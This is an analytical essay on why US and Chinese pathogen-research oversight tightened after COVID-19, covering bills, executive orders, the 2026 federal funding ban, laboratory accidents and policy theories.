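In early 2020 some pathogen researchers privately wondered whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory, according to Undark. Fauci and Francis Collins took part in discussions that acknowledged the possibility. The public learned of those discussions more than a year later, through a lawsuit over government records. By then several prominent scientists had published letters dismissing the idea. Many people concluded there had been a cover-up, and by 2021 laboratory safety had become a partisan issue.

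Late that year Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, introduced a bill to restrict gain-of-function research. He said the government "should not provide another dime in funding" for it until more was known about the pandemic's origin. Republicans then tried to pass state laws in Texas, Wisconsin and Florida, but succeeded only in Florida, in 2023. The recombinant DNA controversy of the 1970s had also led to binding law in several places, but local action then depended on where the laboratories were rather than on which party was in control.

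In December 2024 a House subcommittee finished its investigation and split along party lines over the virus's origin. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Republican majority thought the virus had probably emerged from a laboratory or research accident, while the Democratic minority thought a laboratory origin and a natural one both remained plausible. The parties were therefore closer on the facts than their rhetoric suggested.

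Members of both parties also criticised EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. At a hearing in May 2024, they faulted it for failing to meet reporting requirements, which they could do without agreeing on the pandemic's origin. Democrats stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that EcoHealth's research started the pandemic. The Biden administration suspended the nonprofit's grants two weeks after the hearing.

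### Does oversight need a proven leak?

Some scientists thought the new proposals rested on a mistake. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that a laboratory leak was plausible but not probable, and that the bills wrongly assumed one had happened. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the research worrying policymakers was far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in nature. Other researchers objected that the United States would be restricting its own laboratories because of alleged lapses in China. In *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (University of Sydney, 2025), experts accused journalists of promoting an anti-science agenda through false balance.

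The opposing argument is that research needs stronger oversight whichever origin is true. Marc Lipsitch published his case against the riskiest influenza experiments in 2014, five years before the Wuhan outbreak, so it could not depend on how that outbreak began. The pandemic showed how much damage a new virus can do, which matters for any experiment that might create one. In April 2025, France's National Academy of Medicine reached no firm conclusion about the origin, but still used the question as a starting point for recommendations on preventing and responding to emerging diseases.

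An experiment at the Wuhan institute supports this view. Researchers working under an NIH grant put the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1 and found that the result could infect human cells. NIH reportedly decided that the project fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework, and the project's defenders said WIV1 could already infect human cells. WIV1 is not closely related to SARS-CoV-2, so this work did not cause the pandemic. One can still reasonably ask whether such an experiment should have had federal review.

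The argument that oversight is needed whatever the pandemic's origin is the stronger one, because a proven animal origin would not make laboratories any safer. Goodrum's objection is convincing against a bill justified only by a supposed leak, but it doesn't apply to a rule with independent reasons behind it. Such rules can still be badly designed, and some have left researchers waiting years for a federal decision.

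This argument is politically weak, though. Anyone who argues that the origin doesn't matter can't claim, as advocates usually do, that the proposal would have prevented the disaster. Supporters who were sure of a leak could still claim this, and they were naturally louder. "So of course we're yelling," said Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist who co-founded the campaign group Biosafety Now.

### A wider net for funded research

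The executive branch mostly took the approach that did not depend on the pandemic's origin. In January 2020, before most Americans were paying attention to the virus, the NSABB was discussing how open the federal review of risky experiments should be. The government gave the board a broader assignment in 2022, and it published its recommendations in March 2023.

The board found the 2017 framework too narrow. It wanted to include pathogens that were only moderately transmissible and virulent, and to cover research that might turn any pathogen into a serious threat, even if the original posed little danger. It recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development. It also wanted the separate policy on dual-use research to cover far more than its original short list of agents and toxins.

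Adoption was uneven under the existing system too. The Congressional Research Service notes that HHS was the only agency to create a review process under the 2017 White House guidance.

The White House science office adopted much of this advice in May 2024. Its new policy divides research into two categories. Category 1 is dual-use research on a longer list of agents, which the researcher's institution and the funding agency review together. Category 2 is work that could create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and it also needs approval from the federal department that pays for it. The policy makes researchers responsible for identifying such work in their own proposals and increases the requirements for reporting safety breaches.

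Like its predecessors, this policy was a funding condition, step five on the seven-step scale. Several scientists told Undark that it was a step in the right direction, but Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who had drafted the Cambridge Working Group's statement in 2014, said that compared with a federal law "this policy is like smoke". The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order directed the science office to revise or replace it.

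Congress considered a stronger measure, the Risky Research Review Act, from the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul. It would have created an independent board, appointed by the president, with the power to block federal funding for research that could make certain pathogens more dangerous. In September 2024, 14 of the 15 members of a Senate committee supported the bill. The committee's Democratic chairman, Gary Peters, called it "a good compromise".

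The vote shows that partisan disagreement about the pandemic did not rule out a bipartisan bill. But three biosafety professionals warned that the board could review all life sciences proposals, not just risky ones, and might come under political pressure. The American Society for Microbiology, which had supported the laws on select agents, opposed the bill. Its director of federal affairs, Amalia Corby, asked what the bill would add while agencies were implementing the new policy. As it had after the H5N1 papers, action by the executive branch gave opponents a reason to call a law unnecessary. The bill did not become law in that Congress.

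### The section that did pass

Congress had already legislated in December 2022, when it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a spending bill of about $1.7 trillion. One section, now 42 U.S.C. 6627, deals directly with enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential.

The section required the White House science office to review federal policy on this research, establish or update a policy within a year, and revisit it at least every four years. The policy came in May 2024, more than four months late. The section also barred HHS from funding certain research by foreign institutions in "countries of concern" if the work involves pathogens of pandemic potential or select agents.

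This is formally a statute, step seven on the scale, but it is weaker than that suggests. It creates no licence, inspection or criminal offence for American laboratories. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must maintain a funding condition but can largely decide what that condition contains. Its main practical effect is to prevent a president from simply letting the subject drop, which has some value given that the NSABB's 2007 proposal had waited five years.

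Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, sponsored the Act. Burr's bill on laboratory safety had died in committee in 2009, but this time his proposals were part of a bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. Section 511 of the 1996 terrorism law and the registration rules of 2002 had also become law as parts of larger bills. Being attached to a larger bill seems to matter more for a pathogen provision than having majority support of its own.

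The foreign funding ban also fits the pattern of the terrorism statutes. The institutions it restrains are abroad and have no representatives in Congress, so few legislators had a reason to defend them. Members who suspected the Wuhan laboratory could support the ban, and so could members who thought only that American agencies cannot supervise work in a country that withholds safety records.

Congress also avoided the question of origin. Murray and Burr's original bill would have set up an independent task force to investigate the pandemic, modelled on the commission that examined the September 11 attacks, but the final version left it out. Legislators could agree more easily on a modest rule for future research than on an inquiry into whether past research had caused the pandemic.

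### China's law

China's Biosecurity Law is much broader. The national legislature adopted it in October 2020, and it took effect in April 2021. It covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research and bioterrorism. Its duties apply regardless of who funds the research, and violations carry legal penalties.

Chinese legislators had considered a first draft of the country's biosecurity law in October 2019, about two months before the first known COVID-19 cases. In February 2020 President Xi Jinping called for faster work on the law and described biosecurity as part of national security, a move that political scientists call securitization. The pandemic sped up an existing proposal, as an oil spill had done for the Oil Pollution Act.

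China's law shows that a state can tighten its rules on laboratories while denying that one of them caused the pandemic. The government maintains that the virus arrived from abroad on frozen goods, an explanation for which SAGO found no supporting evidence. The law is less useful as a guide to what Congress might have done, because China's legislature rarely resists a priority of the leadership.

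### Did the pandemic dull later shocks?

A long crisis could also affect how people respond to the next event. A 2026 article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, argues that the volume of information and misinformation about COVID-19, together with political polarisation, has weakened the power of focusing events and of the stories that advocates tell about them. The researchers tested this by using Google searches to track public interest in 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six afterwards. Interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic than for those before it.

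Google searches about hurricanes may have declined during the pandemic because people had something bigger to worry about. The continued decline afterwards fits numbing better. But six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ greatly in how many people they threaten and how much they destroy. People may also have become used to hurricanes, as Birkland would expect when events stop being rare, or started looking for news elsewhere. Searches also measure public curiosity, whereas the H5N1 papers changed policy mainly because officials and specialists were paying attention.

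## Why did the ban on funding dangerous research come in 2025, and by executive order?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, fifteen weeks after taking office and one day before the Biden administration's 2024 policy was due to take effect. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the text of the order, mentions only one event, COVID-19, which had begun more than five years earlier. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern. It also directed agencies to suspend such research in the United States and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

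NIH stopped accepting new applications for this work two days later. A second notice, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), extended the restrictions to existing projects on 18 June, and in July NIH suspended funding for 40 of them. Britschgi's *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) reports that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list of suspended projects, because it was full of low-risk work on bacteria and fungi and contained almost nothing on viruses. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that about half the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

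Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of the research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report their own projects. The order's broad definition may also have contributed, because it covers experiments that make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research.

The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025 but came out almost eleven months late, on 28 July 2026. Bryce Nickels of Biosafety Now and Edward Hammond, who had exposed the Texas A&M case, advised NIH on the subject until they lost their posts in August 2025. Nickels told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The arguments he had witnessed were about how much the public would learn and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

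### What the policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is a 12-page document dated 20 July. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a test with two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The seven outcomes are:

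- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful drugs and other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
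- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus

The first five outcomes cover six of the seven kinds of experiment on the Fink committee's 2004 list. The committee wanted other scientists to review such experiments, whereas the new policy denies federal money to those that meet both parts of the test. The new policy also applies to any biological agent, while the 2012 policy covered only 15.

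| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a federal review body finds that it does not meet the definition above |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

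The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart. Research is potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", and prohibited if the risk is "substantial". The policy gives no figures for either, so a scientist has to judge the difference before applying for funding.

### How a proposal gets through

1. The lead scientist decides whether the work falls into either gain-of-function category and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
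2. If the answer may be yes, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they prepare a full assessment and a plan for modifying the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Work that is critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency can get a faster review.
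5. The funding agency makes the decision.

The review body is officially "independent" and "third-party", but the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and it only gives recommendations. Its one useful power is to audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Under the earlier system, nobody checked in this way whether an agency had overlooked a risky project. Britschgi points out that creating a public body fully independent of the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress.

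Scientists and institutions certify their answers under penalty of law. Every grant must include a term that makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act. That act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. An agency can also revoke current funding and bar the scientist or the institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the danger can lead to the same ban. These terms give a funding condition some of the force of a statute, but only over scientists and institutions that accept the money.

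### Where the ban stops

The government has banned paying for this research, but anyone with private money may still do it. On the seven-step scale, the 2025 suspension was a funding pause (step four) and the policy is a funding condition (step five). An institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research against the definitions and report any dangerous work that others pay for. The policy encourages the institution to stop that work but does not require it to.

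According to a footnote on the first page, "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by American institutions. The executive order had called for a strategy on privately funded research, and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers, within 180 days. That deadline passed on 1 November 2025. The footnote, more than eight months later, says only that a working group will explore the options.

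The policy also exempts purely computational research unless an institution, person or country of concern is involved. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but a proposal to make it in a laboratory has to go through the process above. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

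### Too broad or too weak?

The day after the release, ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the definitions were broad, the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous work was unclear, and the penalties were high. It expected the ban to weaken the country's preparations for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead.

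In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes two scientists who had disagreed about earlier rules. Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally. Marc Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive".

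Supporters of the order deny that the research protects anyone. When Trump signed it, Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said, "The conduct of this research does not protect us from pandemics," and warned that an accidental leak could cause one. Supporters can also point out that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Ebright called the order a "major step". He later feared that the final policy would apply only to China and other countries of concern, but it went further than that, at least on paper.

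Both sides can draw on GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), which found broad consensus that the research can be dangerous but no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. But that finding comes from a small literature. Of the 11 scholarly sources GAO used, seven were commentaries and only two were research articles.

The objection to the wording seems stronger than the prediction of harm to preparedness, which depends on how many projects the reviewers stop. A footnote to the definition calls for weighing medical benefits against possible harm, but the main table prohibits dangerous research outright, with no waiver. Depending on how strict they are, officials could ignore the footnote or use it to keep a project out of the prohibited category. The tuberculosis suspensions show that officials can be strict about the wrong projects.

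Agencies were supposed to settle such questions in guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called for it within 120 days and kept the suspended projects on hold until then. Counted from 20 July, the deadlines were 18 October for the review body and 17 November for the guidance. No agency appears to have published guidance by early December. Another passage of the policy allows agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, so they may not consider themselves late.

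NIH has meanwhile proposed to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which succeeded those Fredrickson issued in 1976. The draft, which NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) opened to the public in August, would cover unmodified pathogens as well as genetically modified ones. But NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026) confirms that the rules would still be a condition of NIH grants.

### An election or a delayed reaction?

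Kingdon expected a new administration to look for problems that suited its favoured proposals, and the order fits that description well. Bhattacharya and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had both asserted that gain-of-function research created the COVID-19 virus. In a March 2025 press release from Senator Rand Paul's office, Representative Morgan Griffith already mentioned reports that an order was coming. The administration had changed since the previous autumn, but the evidence about the pandemic had changed little, apart from the CIA's low-confidence shift towards a laboratory origin.

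However, the pandemic's effect may have been slow. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the NSABB put its January 2020 discussions on hold to work on the pandemic, so the pandemic at first delayed the policy it would later encourage. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the 2024 policy to the pandemic and to concerns about American-funded work in Wuhan. The Senate committee voted for Paul's Risky Research Review Act six weeks before the 2024 election.

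Oversight was therefore getting stricter under a Democratic president, and the delayed reaction explains that trend. It does not explain why the government dropped the stricter 2024 policy the day before it was due to start. If the Democrats had won the 2024 election, the policy would most likely have taken effect on 6 May 2025, and the riskiest projects would have needed a department's approval. Instead, the new administration suspended some projects and left the rest under older rules for more than a year. In January 2026 GAO still described the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 as the ones in force.

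Most likely, the pandemic made the risks of this research a political problem, and the election opened a policy window for acting on it. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because anger about the pandemic helped bring some critics of the research into office. But the election better explains why the government acted in 2025 and why it chose a ban over more review.

The missed deadlines also suggest that windows that open in the politics stream can stay open longer than those that open after a disaster. Public attention to a disaster can fade within eleven months, but the administration could miss its own deadline by that much and still issue the policy because the same people were in charge.

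An executive order was the obvious tool for them, because the president already controlled the grants and an order needed no vote in Congress. The 2022 provision on enhanced pathogens also gave the science office a legal duty to review federal policy, and both the order and the policy cite that provision. A later president can replace the policy just as easily, as Trump replaced Biden's.

### Why Congress has not followed

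The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), S. 854, has got the furthest. Paul reintroduced it in March 2025 with Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, as a cosponsor. The committee approved it 11–2 that July, with two Democrats against, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. It has been on the Senate calendar since September 2025. Modern Action, a website that tracks bills, still listed it as waiting for floor action in August 2026, and there is no sign of a vote since.

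The other bills include:

- **H.R. 1864**, Griffith's companion to S. 854 in the House.
- **S. 738**, from February 2025, which would deny federal research grants to institutions that do gain-of-function research on certain pathogens.
- **H.R. 3677** and **H.R. 4729**, which would turn the executive order into law. Their sponsors introduced them in June and July 2025, and both went to committee.
- **The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026**, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton supports. It would set safety standards for companies that sell genetic material, so it regulates a product more than an experiment.

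The delay probably had more to do with the lack of a finished policy from the executive branch than with scientists' opposition, which does not fit well with the lopsided committee votes. In May 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) suggested that Congress could consider how the bills would interact with the science office's final policy, which then took another 14 months. Supporters argued in the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* that S. 854 complemented the order, but the pending policy gave legislators with other priorities an easy reason to wait.

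The White House also seems not to have sent Congress the proposal on private research that the order called for. In 2001, by contrast, the Justice Department had a draft ready within days. S. 854 would not cover private research, because its board would control only federal funding. It is also still pending as a standalone bill, not attached to a larger one.

The hearings of 2026 did little to help. On 29 July, the day after the policy came out, Paul's committee questioned Anthony Fauci about the pandemic. He declined to answer dozens of questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). A week later the committee voted 8–5 to hold him in contempt of Congress. Roll Call's *Fauci could face criminal contempt charge following panel vote* (2026) reports that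 Peters tried to delay the decision until Paul agreed to a vote of the full Senate. Paul and Peters, the bill's two sponsors, were now fighting over the past, which Murray and Burr had avoided in 2022 by dropping their proposed inquiry into the pandemic's origin.

A House science subcommittee held a broader hearing on 16 September, with Gronvall among the three witnesses. The subtitle of the hearing, the House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026), was about securing American leadership in "a global race". Legis1, a legislative news service, reported before the hearing that members of the House biotechnology caucus were most concerned about intellectual property and the use of AI in making genes, and that they did not plan to push new legislation before the end of the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that have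 not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced.

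## Which conditions separate the triggers that produced statutes from the rest?

Since 1974, Congress has passed three statutes that restrict who may hold or transfer dangerous pathogens. They passed in 1996, 2001 and 2002, and all followed terrorist attacks. In 2022, after the pandemic, Congress added a section that mostly puts duties on the government itself. The table compares the six main triggers on six conditions that might explain the difference.

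| Trigger | Deaths | Hostile intent | Agreed cause | Ready bill or vehicle | Organised opposition by scientists | Agency able to act without Congress | Outcome (step on the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–78 | None | No | No harm to explain | Bills, no vehicle | Yes | Yes, for funded work | Guideline (3), compulsory for grantees |
| Attacks of 1995 | At least 181, none from a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Vehicle | No | Doubtful | Statute (7) |
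| Attacks of 2001 | Nearly 3,000, five of them from anthrax | Yes | Hijackings yes, letters no | Both | No | No | Two statutes (7) |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | None | No | No harm to explain | Neither | Partly | Yes, for funded work | Funding condition (5) |
| Laboratory mishaps, 2014 | None | No | Yes | Neither | Yes | Yes, for funded work | Funding pause (4), then condition (5) |
| COVID-19 | More than 7 million reported | No | No | Vehicle for one section | Yes | Yes, for funded work | Funding conditions (5) and one weak statute (7) |

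A vehicle here is a larger bill that is likely to pass anyway and can include a provision on pathogens. The column on agencies records whether the executive branch could have used its existing powers to do most of what people were demanding. The entry for 1995 is doubtful because section 361 of the Public Health Service Act might have covered transfers of pathogens, although the health department's lawyers had been wary of a similarly broad use in 1978.

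### What could be necessary or sufficient

A condition is necessary if no statute passes without it, and sufficient if a statute always follows when it is present. The three statutes that restrict people outside government matter most for this test.

COVID-19 killed roughly two thousand times as many people as the other five triggers combined but did not lead to a statute of that kind, so deaths are not sufficient. Deaths from a pathogen are not necessary either, because the 1995 attacks involved none and the Justice Department had drafted most of what became section 817 before anyone knew about the anthrax letters.

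Hostile intent fits the pattern in the table best, because it was present in 1995 and 2001 and absent from the other four triggers. But the Oregon cult's salmonella attack of 1984 did not lead to such a statute, so hostile intent is not enough on its own. It may matter only when the public sees an event as an attack.

Agreement about the cause of an event seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a statute. Congress made laboratories register in 2002 without knowing who had mailed the anthrax, and passed nothing in 2014, when CDC could explain its own mistakes in detail. Disagreement about the cause probably mattered more after COVID-19, when it also led people to disagree about the remedy.

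A finished bill has not been enough to produce a statute. The bills of 1977, the laboratory safety bill of 2009 and, so far, the Risky Research Review Act have all failed to become law as separate bills. The pathogen provisions that did pass, including the weak section of 2022, were all parts of larger bills. A larger bill therefore looks necessary, but its availability explains less than it seems to, because in 1996 and 2001 the attacks had created that bill or given it most of its momentum. A larger bill is clearly not sufficient, since Congress passes large spending bills in most years without adding rules for laboratories.

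Scientists did not organise against the terrorism statutes, and their main society helped with some of the provisions. But a lack of organised opposition is not enough for a bill to pass. The 2009 bill died in committee even though it seems to have met complaints more than organised resistance. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*, about a bill with the same main provisions as the 2009 one, the Cornell virologist Edward Dubovi worried that researchers might decide the work was "not worth the effort".

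The column on agencies is almost the exact opposite of the outcomes. Congress passed no statute restricting American laboratories where an agency could act alone. But a lack of agency power was not enough to produce a law. Congress knew about the gap in the rules on possession by 1999 and did not close it until after the attacks of 2001.

This leaves four conditions that might each be necessary for a strong statute: hostile intent, a legislative vehicle, no organised opposition from scientists, and no agency that can do the job alone. None is sufficient, and the table can't show whether all four are needed.

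### Two deaths in American laboratories

None of the six triggers was an accident that killed a few people. Two American cases help to fill that gap.

In September 2009 a 60-year-old researcher at the University of Chicago died about 13 hours after reaching hospital. He had worked with a weakened strain of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, that has trouble taking up iron. The strain had no record of infecting laboratory workers, and the select agent rules exempted it. CDC's *Fatal Laboratory-Acquired Infection with an Attenuated Yersinia pestis Strain* reports that he turned out to have haemochromatosis, an inherited condition that overloads the body with iron. The extra iron may have made up for the strain's poor uptake. He had not always worn gloves and had missed some of the required safety training.

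Nobody else fell ill. UChicago Medicine said in its statement, *Rare infection may have caused death of Chicago scientist*, that there did not appear to be a threat to the public. CDC responded with advice, which is step two on the scale. It advised researchers to take the recommended precautions even with weakened strains, and told institutions to watch for unexplained illness among laboratory staff.

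Larry Wayne Harris had bought the same species of bacterium in 1995. He hurt nobody, yet his order helped to get section 511 into law, while a death from plague led only to recommendations. The comparison is imperfect because by 2009 the law already covered virulent plague, the Chicago strain was close to harmless for most people, and no bombing had prompted a bill to which Congress could add new rules. Still, the amount of harm doesn't easily explain the difference.

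The other death was that of Richard Din, a 25-year-old researcher at the Veterans Affairs Medical Center in San Francisco, who was working on a vaccine against *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. He developed a headache and fever on the evening of 27 April 2012, lost consciousness on the way to hospital the next morning, and died about three hours after he arrived. *Fatal Meningococcal Disease in a Laboratory Worker* (Sheets, Harriman and colleagues, 2014) describes staff handling live cultures on an open bench instead of in a safety cabinet. The laboratory had also not offered them the recommended vaccine, although that vaccine would not have protected Din against the type that killed him.

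The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found three serious violations. It could require the centre to correct them, but it cannot penalise a federal agency as it would a private company, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Issues Notice in VA Lab Worker's Death* (2013). Din fell ill the day after the Senate hearing on the H5N1 experiments, which had infected no people. His death resulted from more ordinary research and led to no federal statute.

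Neither organism was a select agent, so the Federal Select Agent Program can still state that regulated work has killed no laboratory worker since 2003. Both deaths therefore exposed a gap in the law, as Harris's order had, but Congress did not close this one.

These cases show that a death does not always lead to a statute. But each victim worked with the organism that killed him and infected nobody else, so there was no wider group of victims to demand a law. The cases are therefore much weaker evidence about what would follow an accident that killed fifty people in the surrounding neighbourhood. Accidental deaths have sometimes led to tighter controls elsewhere. After the medical photographer Janet Parker caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in 1978 and became the last person to die of it, the World Health Organization restricted stocks of the virus to two laboratories, according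 to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of lab leaks*.

### A SARS escape in Beijing

In March 2004, a 26-year-old researcher at the national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. Her mother, who had cared for her, died. UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says* reports nine linked cases, including a nurse and a second researcher.

Investigators did not identify the cause at once. China Daily's *Regulations passed to prevent virus spread* (2004) gives the later official explanation that researchers had used an untested method to kill the virus and had not checked the result. CDC made a similar mistake with anthrax ten years later. The director and deputy director of China's disease control centre resigned, and three more officials lost their posts.

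That November the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 424, a regulation of 72 articles. It applies to laboratories throughout the country, including privately funded ones, although military laboratories have their own supervisors. Laboratories at biosafety levels 1 and 2 may not work on the more dangerous pathogens. Those at levels 3 and 4 need national accreditation, a certificate, and official approval for each such pathogen they want to study. At least two people must carry out the work together, and the institution must report a leak within two hours. If a violation spreads disease, those responsible can lose their jobs and, if the violation is a crime, be prosecuted.

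These strict national rules followed one accidental death. They were closest to regulation, step six on the scale, because the legislature did not pass them. They reached much further than anything the United States has adopted after a laboratory accident.

The escape's contribution is less certain. China Daily reports that the cabinet acted in response to it, but *Chinese Biosafety Laws and Regulations* (Hu, Xiang and colleagues, 2014) attributes the wider overhaul to the original SARS epidemic, which killed nearly 350 people in mainland China in 2003. Part of the policy was also ready before the government told the World Health Organization about the escape. Two ministries had issued laboratory standards without penalties in December 2002 and October 2003, and a compulsory national standard appeared on 5 April 2004. Most likely the epidemic started the reform, and the escape made it faster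 and more punitive.

China's cabinet could bind every laboratory by decree, so it did not need an attack or a larger bill. American agencies could also act alone in 2011 and 2014, but mainly by attaching conditions to their own funding. The table's column on agencies is too crude to show this difference.

Strict rules also do not guarantee safety. In 2019, a release in the Chinese city of Lanzhou infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, according to Timelines Wiki.

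### Respected scientists and feared outsiders

Anne Schneider and Helen Ingram, two American political scientists, have a theory that would explain why hostile intent matters so much. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argue that the popular image of the people a policy is aimed at influences both the agenda and the choice of policy tools. They describe four types of group:

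- **Advantaged** groups are powerful and respected, and tend to receive benefits and voluntary measures.
- **Contenders** are powerful but distrusted.
- **Dependents** have little power but attract sympathy.
- **Deviants** have little power and a threatening image, and tend to receive punishment.

American policy on pathogens mostly follows this pattern. Congress threatened felons, fugitives and certain foreigners with prison but left approved scientists mostly free to choose their experiments. The theory can also account for the harsher policy of 2026. It requires a group's image to change before the rules do, and many Republicans had already come to distrust virologists.

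The political scientist Robert Lieberman objected that the theory is circular, because a group's image explains the policy and the policy also helps to create the image. Ingram and Schneider, who developed the theory, replied in their exchange with him, *Social Construction (Continued)*, that they wanted to understand how images shape policies, which then affect how citizens see things and whether they take part in politics. Such a feedback loop is possible, but anyone who applies the theory still needs a measure of the group's image from before the decision. Otherwise, it is too easy to infer that scientists were respected from the fact that Congress spared them.

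This could easily happen with Cambridge. Its council imposed binding rules on Harvard biologists, who look like an advantaged group. The theory still fits if the mayor saw the university as a contender, and he probably did, but changing a group's label to fit each result doesn't test the theory.

The wider literature has this problem too. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues found 111 empirical applications of the theory between 1993 and 2013 in *Social Construction and Policy Design*. Yet almost 25 years after the original article, Kreitzer and Smith noted in *Reproducible and Replicable* that nobody had systematically sorted real groups into the four types or checked how far people agreed about them.

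### A risk to manage or a threat to stop

Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, focus more on how people describe the danger than on whom they blame. They start from securitization theory, which studies how people justify unusual measures by persuading an audience that an issue is a matter of security. They divide this process into "riskification", which presents the danger as diffuse or distant and something experts should assess and manage, and "threatification", which presents it as immediate and requiring drastic action.

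Kelle and Dando place the Fink report, the NSABB's 2007 proposal and the influenza policies from 2012 to 2024 in the first category. Scientists led most of these discussions and, in Kelle and Dando's view, used their authority to limit the controls. For example, the Fink committee considered an experiment showing that a smallpox protein was nearly a hundred times more active against part of the human immune system than the matching protein in the vaccine virus. The committee thought publication had been useful because other researchers could now look for ways to disable the protein. The NSABB's first principle in 2007 was that the default should be "the unfettered progress and communication of science".

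After COVID-19, politicians who suspected a laboratory leak played a larger part in the debate. At a Senate hearing in June 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and Richard Ebright agreed that scientists in this field should not regulate themselves and that the rules needed the force of law. The 2025 executive order then presented the research as a danger to American lives, which Kelle and Dando treat as threatification.

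The distinction explains the severity of the new rules quite well, because officials who regard an experiment as an immediate threat have less reason to weigh its benefits. Under the earlier approach, reviewers weighed each experiment's benefits against its risks, but only four projects had ever gone through the federal reviews, according to an analysis by Epstein that Kelle and Dando cite.

Kelle and Dando describe the measures that followed the pandemic as "legally-enforced", but the 2025 order and the 2026 policy both work through federal funding, as the 2012 policy did. The law that Romney and Ebright wanted had still not passed by December 2026.

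Kelle and Dando treat the terrorism statutes only as background to their three cases, so they have not tested the distinction on the clearest contrast in the record, though it would probably fit that contrast fairly well. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, people saw biological dangers largely as matters of laboratory safety and arms control before 2001. After the anthrax letters, officials warned that bioterrorists would strike sooner or later.

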